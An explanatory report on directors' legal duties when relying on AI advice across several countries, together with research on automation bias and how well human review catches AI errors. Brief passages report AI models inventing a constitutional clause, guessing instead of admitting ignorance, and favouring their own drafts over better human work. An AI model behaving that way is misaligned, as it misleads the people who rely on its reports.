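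BaFin set out general principles for using algorithms in decision-making in June 2021. It holds senior management responsible for automated processes too, and expects managers to have adequate technical understanding. It also expects companies to involve people in interpreting and using the results, more so for critical decisions, and to have a fallback if the system fails. In December 2025 BaFin added non-binding guidance on the IT risks of AI, based on the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which makes the management body ultimately responsible for IT risk at financial companies.

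### From a breach to directors' liability

The AI Act and the GDPR mostly impose their duties on the company, which usually also pays the fines. A breach of Article 22 GDPR can cost up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for breaching Article 26 of the AI Act will generally be €15 million or 3%. Directors become liable through section 93 AktG, because their duty of legality requires them to organise the company so that it complies with the law.

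In 2013, the Regional Court of Munich ordered a former finance director of Siemens to pay the company €15 million because he had not ensured an effective system for preventing bribery. The parties later settled for less. By the same reasoning, directors could be liable for a discriminatory hiring system they never used themselves if nobody in the company was responsible for checking it.

The business judgment rule can still protect decisions about how to comply with these duties. Article 26 lets companies decide how to organise their own resources for human oversight. A board can therefore choose between two trained reviewers per site and one central team, and a court should respect a careful choice even if it later proves worse.

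Where the law is unclear, as with the starting date of Article 86, directors who relied on legal advice that meets the ISION test will probably not be at fault if a court later disagrees with that advice.

The law is unsettled on whether a company can recover a fine from its directors. German courts have disagreed about antitrust fines, and in February 2025 the Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice whether EU law prevents such claims. The answer could also affect whether companies can recover fines under the GDPR and the AI Act. There is less doubt that they can recover other losses, such as compensation paid to rejected applicants or the cost of replacing an unlawful system.

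Directors who breach their duties are liable only for the loss the breach caused. If a company never trained its analysts and one of them misread an AI forecast, the lack of training may help explain a failed investment. The lack of training would be irrelevant if the analyst had used the tool correctly and the investment had failed because the market collapsed.

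## How courts and company laws abroad treat directors who use AI

No German court appears to have ruled yet on whether a director may rely on AI advice. The rulings that German lawyers apply to the question, such as ISION, all concerned advice or forecasts from people. In 2026 KPMG Law still based its analysis on the conditions for relying on human experts, which suggests that there is no leading judgment on AI. A lower court may have addressed the question in an unpublished judgment, since German courts publish only a small share of their judgments. There is more foreign law on the question, above all two Australian judgments from 2026.

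### The Star case

ASIC v Bekier (2026 FCA 196) concerned The Star Entertainment Group, an Australian casino operator. Star did business with junkets, firms that bring wealthy gamblers to casinos. In December 2022 the company regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), sued eleven directors and executives for breaching the duty of care in section 180(1) of the Corporations Act. Two executives admitted breaches before the trial. On 5 March 2026 Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court found against the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the former chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin. He dismissed the case against all seven non-executive directors.

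Star's largest junket, Suncity, had its own gaming room at the Sydney casino. In the 2019 financial year it accounted for about A$5.9 billion of turnover, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026). In May 2018 an email warned Bekier that Suncity's conduct at the casino was breaking the law and exposing Star to unacceptable risk. Around the same time KPMG reported that Star had a high money-laundering risk and no method for assessing the risk from junkets. The board received only a summary of KPMG's reports, and Mallesons' *Oversight* (2026) notes that the summary omitted key findings. Bekier and Martin knew about Suncity's criminal activities but did not tell the board, and Martin had removed information about Suncity from a draft board paper.

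Bekier invoked the Australian business judgment rule for his handling of the junkets, but he testified that he had not considered the matter. The judge found that he had made no conscious decision, so the rule did not protect him. A German court would probably reach the same conclusion, since the German rule does not protect a board that lets a claim lapse without noticing.

The non-executive directors had approved higher credit limits for two junket operators in November 2017 and February 2018. ASIC argued that they should have used these votes to ask whether Star ought to deal with the operators at all. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Star Decision* explains why this argument failed. An independent report in December 2016 had found Star's controls adequate, and a government review in 2017 had also gone well. The judge thought a reasonable director would have assumed that management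 was still handling the risk and would raise any serious problem.

ASIC was also accusing the executives of withholding the information it said the directors should have acted on. It could not prove that the directors had this information or should have had it, and Justice Lee thought hindsight had clouded its case. He held that directors may rely on management without checking unless they know or should know something that makes this unsafe. He thought the board should have pressed management harder, but he meant this as advice on good governance, not a finding of breach.

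In June the court fined Bekier A$700,000 and barred him from managing companies for six years. It fined Martin A$400,000 and barred her for seven years. Both appealed on 14 July 2026 (ASIC, *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified*, 2026), so the findings against them may be overturned. ASIC has accepted that it lost its case against the non-executive directors.

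### What Justice Lee said about AI summaries

The non-executive directors had also argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to read such long board papers, some of which arrived minutes before a meeting. Justice Lee agreed that the papers were often too long and too late, but rejected the excuse because a board has to control the information it receives. An appendix in one 235-page pack from December 2017 noted that a junket operator had reportedly been detained in China over alleged money laundering, but the paper in front of the appendix did not mention it.

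He then considered AI as a possible remedy. He saw considerable potential in it and thought it naive to deny that many directors already use it privately to prepare for meetings. But he wanted boards to adopt formal policies, and according to Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026) he did not accept AI summaries as a substitute for careful reading. He thought directors should receive papers that they can digest without AI. According to the court's headnote, which Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment)* (2026) reproduces, technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace human judgment".

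Other courts need not follow these remarks, because nobody in the case had relied on AI and the judge would have reached the same result without mentioning it. They may still find the remarks persuasive. In a lecture that May, the Chief Justice of New South Wales endorsed the call for formal policies. *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026) suggests that management should tell the board whether it used AI in a paper, how it checked the output and whether it considers the result reliable.

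A director's defence could depend heavily on who summarises a report. Star's managers left the key findings out of their summary of KPMG's reports, so the directors could not have found them in their papers. If the directors had received the full reports and each director's AI tool had left out the same findings, the warning would have been in their papers, and they would probably have had a much weaker defence.

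Directors run less risk if they use AI to suggest extra questions than if they use it to summarise, because a poor question wastes a few minutes while a poor summary can hide a risk for years. *AI and board reporting*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), describes a director who gave a model breaking takeover news and public information about the company, then asked what the investor Warren Buffett and the strategy scholar Michael Porter would want to know.

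### ChatGPT as the only adviser

Two directors acted on AI advice in WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber, which the Supreme Court of New South Wales decided on 10 July 2026. The case is officially reported as In the matter of Lanmar Pty Ltd (No 2). Lanmar, a defence consultancy with about 40 employees, had three directors who each controlled a third of the shares. In early 2025, while Lanmar was preparing a bid for a large naval contract, Martin Drebber and Peter O'Connor decided that the third director, Drew Landes, was contributing too little.

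The two men asked ChatGPT what to do. It produced a document called "HR problem resolution" that treated Landes as an underperforming employee (Cole and Cooper, *When artificial intelligence and the law collide*). The plan included steps that could have breached the two men's duties, such as moving business to companies without Landes, and ended with him as little more than a passive shareholder. ChatGPT also cited a clause in the company's constitution that did not exist (Neely 2026, *AI in the boardroom*).

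Over the following months Drebber and O'Connor hired staff without Landes, demanded control of the finances, shut him out of the bid and told the company's bank not to speak to him. Landes objected in writing that he was a director and not a member of staff, but they carried on.

Justice Ashley Black found that this was oppression, meaning commercially unfair treatment of a shareholder. He accepted that the two may well have believed that Landes was underperforming. But they had excluded him without giving his company a reasonable chance to sell its shares, and had stopped dividends in order to cut off its income. The judge could not order them to buy the shares because he found both sides' expert valuations unreliable. Instead, he appointed a receiver to sell all the company's shares, including those held by Drebber's and O'Connor's companies.

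The same conduct would presumably have been oppressive if a bad lawyer had advised it, so the ruling does not create a special rule for AI, but it shows how a court may regard the choice of adviser. The judge wrote that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser" on company law, as quoted in Australasian Lawyer's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm*, and noted that the two had not taken legal advice.

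The directors would have failed the ISION test on both qualification and the plausibility check. Someone without legal training could have doubted a plan that treated the owner of a third of the company as an employee, particularly after he had pointed out the mistake. A better model might have identified the problem as one of company law, but the directors would still have had no qualified person to vouch for the answer.

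### Statutes that protect reliance on people

Section 189 of Australia's Corporations Act presumes that a director's reliance on information or advice from employees, professional advisers, other directors or board committees was reasonable, provided the director relied on it in good faith and after an independent assessment. On Bell's reading, a person must give or prepare the advice, so a chatbot's answer does not qualify. An employee or adviser may use AI, but the director may then need grounds to believe that this person uses it competently. Bell also asks how a director can assess advice independently when nobody can know the data or reasoning behind it. Langenbucher disagrees with Dubovitskaya and Buchholz over the same difficulty.

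Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where section 141(e) of the General Corporation Law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects reliance on any other person if the director reasonably believes that the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence, and if the person was chosen with reasonable care on the company's behalf.

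An AI system fits these conditions badly because it is not a person or a member of a profession, and choosing software carefully is not obviously the same as selecting an expert. A director could argue that a saved AI report is one of the company's "records", but then anyone could turn an unchecked output into protected information by filing it. It is safer for a finance director to check the AI valuation and present it under their own name, because the board can then rely on an officer. Under the Delaware Supreme Court's 2000 decision in Brehm v Eisner, the directors would still lose protection if they did not actually rely on the officer, or if a fault in the valuation was so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent.

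Delaware directors also need the protection of section 141(e) less than German directors would. Courts presume that they acted on an informed basis, and a claimant must usually show gross negligence. A company's charter can exclude directors' liability for damages, except for disloyalty or bad faith. Delaware directors would therefore rarely have to pay damages for a careless decision based on AI.

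The company can still pay heavily. Bell describes Fortis Advisors v Krafton, a 2026 contract case in Delaware's Court of Chancery. Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, had bought the studio behind Subnautica and agreed to pay a further $250 million if sales were high enough. When forecasts for the sequel suggested that Krafton would owe the money, its chief executive looked for a way to avoid paying. Krafton's legal team warned him that dismissing key employees would not settle the matter and could lead to a lawsuit. He then asked ChatGPT for advice and followed almost all its recommendations.

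The court found that Krafton had breached the contract by dismissing the employees without valid cause and by taking control of the studio. Krafton's chief executive had deleted the chats, but ChatGPT's answers still became evidence against him. Unlike Drebber and O'Connor, who never asked a lawyer, he had sound human advice and replaced it with advice he preferred. In Germany, he would have broken Strohn's rule that directors may not simply follow the more favourable of two opinions.

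### Independent judgment in the United Kingdom

The UK Companies Act 2006 has no equivalent of Delaware's section 141(e). Section 173 requires directors to exercise independent judgment. They may take advice from people or software but must make up their own minds. Directors do not breach this duty by acting in accordance with an agreement that the company has validly entered into, or in a way that its constitution authorises.

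Neither exception clearly covers a board that informally lets software veto its decisions. Bell reports that the managing director of Deep Knowledge Ventures once said its board had agreed not to approve any investment without confirmation from its algorithm, VITAL. The algorithm had no vote, but under such a practice it could block any investment. Bell also cites Madoff Securities v Raven, a 2013 English ruling that directors breach their duty if a dominant colleague manipulates them into giving up their responsibility altogether. He thinks AI's apparent confidence could have a similar effect.

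Section 174 requires directors to exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence. Every director must meet the standard reasonably expected of someone in that role, and directors with greater knowledge or experience must also use it. If an insurer's board considers an AI forecast of life expectancy, a former actuary on the board must apply an actuary's knowledge. The other members cannot defend themselves by saying they know nothing about forecasts. After the collapse of Barings Bank, the English courts also held that directors who delegate must understand the business well enough to supervise the work.

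In a March 2025 survey by Britain's Institute of Directors, 62.5% of business leaders said they used AI in their work, about half of them only sometimes. In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group announced a specialist AI system for its boardroom, mainly to help executives prepare for meetings. Its developer expects that directors could one day read out an objection from the AI during a discussion. Section 173 would not prevent this, as long as the directors weigh the objection themselves.

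### South Africa's King V code

The Institute of Directors in South Africa published King V, the country's latest corporate governance code, in October 2025. Under the code, the governing body's responsibility for data, information and technology includes AI. Like the German Code, King V is not a statute, but organisations that adopt it must explain how they apply its principles.

Section 76 of South Africa's Companies Act of 2008 protects directors who took reasonably diligent steps to inform themselves and had a rational basis for their decision. It also lets them rely on employees, professionals and committees. Press Portal's *AI in the boardroom* (2026) warns that directors who adopt AI advice uncritically risk personal liability under section 77.

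### How the answers differ from Germany's

| | Can AI count as an adviser? | What must directors read themselves? | Who must prove what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Disputed; an AI answer probably does not excuse a legal mistake | Supervisory board members must work through the reports personally | Directors must prove that they took due care |
| Australia | Not under section 189, which covers people | The board papers; AI summaries are only an aid | The claimant proves the breach; directors generally prove the conditions of the business judgment rule |
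| Delaware | Not by itself under section 141(e) | No fixed amount, but they must consider the important information reasonably available | The claimant must overcome a presumption in the directors' favour |
| United Kingdom | No special protection for relying on any adviser | Enough to understand and supervise the business | The claimant proves the breach; directors must justify any request that the court excuse them |
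| South Africa | Not by itself under section 76, which covers people | Enough to be reasonably informed | Generally, the claimant proves the breach |

The laws differ least on whether AI can count as an adviser. In Australia, Delaware and South Africa, the rules protecting directors who rely on advice were written for human advisers, and Germany's ISION test also assumes that the adviser is a professional.

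Justice Lee's position on what directors must read is close to German law. Neither accepts poor board papers as an excuse, and the German Federal Court of Justice expects a supervisory board to act when management's reports are inadequate.

The largest practical difference from German law is the burden of proof. Star's seven non-executive directors chose not to give evidence, and Justice Lee remarked that parts of their meetings remained obscure because the minutes contained so little. The directors still won because ASIC had to prove its case. In a German claim for damages, they would have had to show what they read, what they asked and why they were satisfied, so the gaps in the minutes could have counted against them. If they had prepared with AI summaries, they would also have had to show that they had read more than the summaries.

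## Does human review catch AI errors?

The duties in the preceding sections are based on the assumption that directors who read AI advice critically will usually notice when it is wrong. Whether they do depends on both the models and the people. The experiments on people mostly involved doctors, consultants or online volunteers, so applying the findings to boards takes some extrapolation.

### How often current models are wrong

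The strongest AI models get most easy questions right on a single try but are less reliable when they have to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try, but averaged 85.8% when they got credit only for being consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

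These figures probably overstate how often the models fail at ordinary office work, because the researchers built the test around questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Misread images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. An AI summary of a board pack may therefore be less reliable on the charts than on the text.

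AA-AnalystAgent, from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, tests work closer to preparing board papers. Models must find and combine figures from real spreadsheets and reports, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as the first step in building a valuation workbook or writing an investment memo. One task is to work out what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five attempts at each, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

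On the other 37.5% of questions, the model was wrong at least once in five attempts. Its error rate on a single attempt was therefore between 7.5%, if it failed each of those questions once, and 37.5%, if it failed them every time. A director who sees one result cannot tell whether the question was one the model always gets right.

Rephrasing a question can also change a model's answer. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested mostly small and older models on questions each asked in several wordings, usually seven to ten. Unlike an ordinary accuracy score, its analysis separates questions that a model answers correctly in every wording from those it answers correctly only in some.

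Models also differ in how often they guess when they do not know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* includes AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong guesses. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, from November 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, from October, gives rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

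A model can have a low guess rate without being knowledgeable. The lowest rate on the list, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declines to answer most questions. A company choosing a tool for its board should still look at both numbers, because a guess in a market analysis looks like any other figure, whereas a blank prompts someone to look the figure up.

Longer assignments leave more room for error. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Graded by hand, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about equally on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. In research tasks the models tended to rely on their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings,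 which is the main purpose of a board summary. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is another reason not to let a model review its own draft.

The figures are improving quickly. In October the leading models had averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) on 11 tasks ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). On a separate test of 240 real freelance jobs, the best model's share of acceptable results rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026 (Welingelichte Kringen, *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, 2026).

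Better models do not necessarily make the remaining errors easier to find. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* argues that the weak spots of the newest models are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. An analyst who learned in 2024 to look for made-up citations may now find none and conclude that the paper is sound. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own research agents have an estimated success rate of 58% on analytical assignments, and that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

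### What people do with a wrong answer

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some of them had a computer that alerted them to most events but occasionally missed one. These students responded to only 59% of the events the computer missed. Students without the computer responded to 97% of the same events, presumably because they were watching the instruments themselves.

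Expertise helps reviewers catch AI errors, but even experts can miss many of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly in 20% of cases, those with moderate experience in 25% and the most experienced in 46%.

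*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest early experiment to a board paper, involving 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some of them received a business case in which the spreadsheet pointed to one answer and the interview notes showed why it was wrong. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI reached the correct recommendation, compared with only 60% to 70% of those using GPT-4, then the strongest model. Current models would probably solve that case, but the consultants had all the material they needed to find the mistake, just as directors do when the decisive condition is deep in the full board pack.

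Recent trials suggest that the tendency persists even after training. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, into two groups. Both groups diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model, but the researchers had planted errors in one group's advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the other group. Many of the doctors must have resisted at least some of the bad advice, or the gap would have been larger.

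Only one of these studies involved people whose jobs resemble a director's. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chip maker Nvidia one month ahead. They then either discussed the question with colleagues or consulted ChatGPT, and forecast again. Those who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by about $2. The ChatGPT group also became more confident, and its forecasts were worse.

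The study covered only one share, and if the price had jumped, the same optimism would have looked like insight. The executives were also getting help with their own forecasts, whereas a board usually examines a finished proposal. Still, talking with colleagues seems to have exposed the executives to other people's doubts, which the AI did not provide. Directors who prepare alone with an assistant and then vote without much discussion would miss those doubts.

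In the Audit Committee Institute's *Audit Committee Quarterly III / 2025*, the management professor Michael Gerlich suggests that such results occur because fluent text makes people feel they have thought a question through. In his interviews, many participants said they had adopted an argument because it "sounded good", and further questioning often showed that they had never considered the main counterarguments. Others edited a few sentences and then regarded the text as their own.

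Gerlich also cites two studies from 2025. Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers how they used AI at work, and those who trusted it more reported less critical thinking. Kosmyna and colleagues measured the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and found less engagement among those who used ChatGPT. Both studies support Gerlich's explanation but do not prove it, because neither tested whether people overlooked errors and neither studied directors.

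### How many errors get through

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an AI tool prepares 100 analyses for a company's boards over several years, and 10 of them contain a serious error. If one person reviews each analysis and catches and corrects 30% of the errors, seven remain when the boards make their decisions.

| Who reviews | Errors caught | Errors that reach the decision |
|---|---|---|
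| Nobody | 0 | 10 |
| One person who catches 30% | 3 | 7 |
| Two people who each catch 30%, independently of each other | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Two people who overlook the same errors | 3 | 7 |
| One person who shares half of the model's mistakes and catches 30% of the rest | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| One person who shares all of the model's mistakes | 0 | 10 |

The last three rows matter most for how a board organises its checks. A second reviewer adds nothing if both reviewers rely on the same market report, or if both believe that 3% growth forever is normal. Adding reviewers therefore does little to improve a review unless they have different information or look for different things.

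Review can also do damage. If the reviewer wrongly "corrects" two of the 90 sound analyses, nine bad ones reach the decision instead of seven. And if the board reads an analysis less carefully because somebody has already checked it, the board is more likely to miss the remaining errors than if there had been no review.

The quality of the tool matters about as much as the quality of the reviewer. Doubling the share of errors the reviewer catches, from 30% to 60%, would cut the seven remaining errors to four. Halving the tool's error rate would cut them to 3.5. A company that spends heavily on training reviewers and nothing on comparing tools neglects what may be the cheaper way to reduce errors.

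Nobody has measured the two starting figures for boards. The 10% error rate is near the lower end of the range implied by the spreadsheet test, and the 30% figure lies between the results for the least and the most experienced radiologists. But a misread mammogram is not much like a flawed investment case, which several people discuss over weeks. A company can get a better estimate by testing its own reviewers. Staff could plant five known errors in an old analysis, give it to the people who normally review such papers, and count how many they find. The errors should vary, since a reviewer who spots a wrong total may overlook a missing condition. This takes an afternoon and would give the supervisory board more information than a statement that "a human reviews all AI output".

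The law does not require reviewers to catch any particular share of errors, and a careful director who misses a well-hidden error has not necessarily breached a duty. If there is no breach, the company bears the loss, so it has its own reason to test whether its reviews work. Directors who have seen a poor test result and change nothing would also find it harder to argue that they reasonably relied on the review.

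### When explanations help

Explanations make wrong answers more persuasive, although they ought to make errors easier to spot. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. Participants relied more on answers that came with an explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

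Five older experiments help explain the difference. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes pointed the wrong way. Participants weighed the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking much easier than solving the maze alone, and people checked more when they could earn a higher payment.

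Neither study tested directors, and maze tasks are very different from takeover decisions, but the mechanism probably applies to boards too. A link to the clause that contains the permit condition lets a director check a statement in a minute. A spreadsheet with live formulas lets the finance director change the growth rate and watch the value fall. Two pages of fluent reasoning save the director little work and may not reveal what influenced the answer. Boards would therefore do better to ask for things they can check quickly than for longer explanations.

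### Forming a view first

Gerlich wants directors to form their own hypothesis before they consult an AI system and to look for opposing positions before they agree on anything. He is concerned about anchoring, because people in his studies often stayed close to the AI's first proposal in language, structure and direction even when they later considered alternatives. In a follow-up experiment with participants from three countries, people who used AI without guidance argued worse than those who had no AI. Those who used AI and were guided through forming a hypothesis, cross-checking and structuring did best. Gerlich's article does not report how large these differences were.

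Earlier experiments support the idea, with reservations. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals to reduce the carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These hurdles reduced over-reliance more than explanations did but did not eliminate it, and participants disliked them. Board members would probably also dislike a portal that hides the AI summary until they have opened the original paper.

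Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed less with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. A director who writes down "€400 million at most" before opening the AI valuation is better protected against a wrong €500 million, but may also dismiss a correct one. Recording a figure first makes sense only if the board investigates a large gap between the two figures and does not simply defend the earlier one.

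The evidence on training is mixed. The doctors in Pakistan made mistakes despite 20 hours of training. In the experiment with consultants, about 60% of those who received an introduction to using GPT-4 got the misleading case right, compared with about 70% of those who used it without one. The introduction may have made them more comfortable with the tool without teaching them when to distrust it. Gerlich's guidance helped, perhaps because it applied while people were working on the task. A board could copy this by printing a few questions on the cover sheet of each AI-assisted proposal. An annual course may satisfy the AI Act's literacy rule but do little to help the board catch AI errors at its next vote.

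### Appointing a critic

Some directors already use AI to argue against proposals. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) describes a director at a company that makes many acquisitions who has an AI system argue against every deal, and a chief executive who has one play an activist investor. Brian Stafford, who heads the board software company Diligent, says this helps boards avoid "awkward" arguments because nobody on the board has to play devil's advocate. These are anecdotes, and nobody has reported whether the objections stopped a bad deal.

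*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that when groups made decisions with an AI recommendation, a language model that argued against the recommendation showed promise in helping them rely on the recommendation more appropriately. But *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that people thought more originally when they faced somebody who really disagreed than when they faced somebody who had been told to disagree. No participants in either study were directors.

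Another weakness of an AI critic that attacks every deal is that an objection alone doesn't show whether this deal is worse than the last. Only the content of the objections can help, and somebody has to judge it. A board could ask the critic for its three strongest objections and assign each to a member, who must either answer it or adopt it. An objection that a member adopts is real dissent, even though the AI produced it. The members still have to have Stafford's "awkward" argument at that point, and a board that uses AI to avoid that argument loses the useful part of the process.

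Mark Freebairn, who leads the board practice at the search firm Odgers, told Birchall that AI could become a new source of groupthink if directors rely too heavily on a tool that few of them understand. *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but also made their answers more alike, so people contributed less knowledge that the AI lacked. On a supervisory board, ten members who prepare with the same assistant may each be better informed and still miss the same risk. Some members could read the original papers before they see any AI output.

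### Whether human advice is any better

Defenders of AI advice can fairly point out that directors have always relied on fallible people. Auditors gave wrong advice in the software start-up case, and a lawyer did in ISION. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) collects evidence on inconsistent judgement from exam grading. In British clinical examinations for doctors, differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one pass or fail result in 25. In a study of computing courses, 28 graders using the same marking scheme hardly agreed with one another and were inconsistent even when regrading the same work. A consultant's valuation gets more thought than an exam paper, but a board that tests its AI tool for consistency and never tests its consultants still applies a double standard.

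AI can also improve people's forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues had 991 people answer forecasting questions. Participants who could consult a strong language model were about a quarter more accurate than those with a weaker one that offered no forecasts. This contradicts the experiment with executives, perhaps because the questions differed. The 991 participants forecast several different events, whereas the executives forecast the price of a popular share that had recently risen steeply, and a model can easily reinforce enthusiasm for such a share.

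*Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* (Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated board meetings held by people and by AI agents about the same fictional company, and rated the AI boards higher. A simulation can show that agents prepare thoroughly and discuss the evidence in an orderly way, but not whether their decisions would have turned out well, because a fictional company has no later results. The agents also had the relevant facts in the case material, while real directors often have to find out what management left out. The study therefore supports using AI to prepare a discussion more strongly than it supports letting AI decide.

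The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, which supports defenders of human review, but worse than the better of the two alone. People added value where they were better at the task than the AI, and tended to reduce accuracy where the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and stronger models have probably widened the range of tasks where people reduce accuracy.

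There is reasonable evidence that AI can give a board a better first analysis, at least for questions with many precedents, but much less evidence that a director's review will then remove the remaining errors. A director who instinctively adjusts a routine sales forecast from a well-tested model will probably make it worse on average. The experiments suggest that review is most valuable when directors add facts that the model lacks, such as why the seller of a takeover target is in a hurry.
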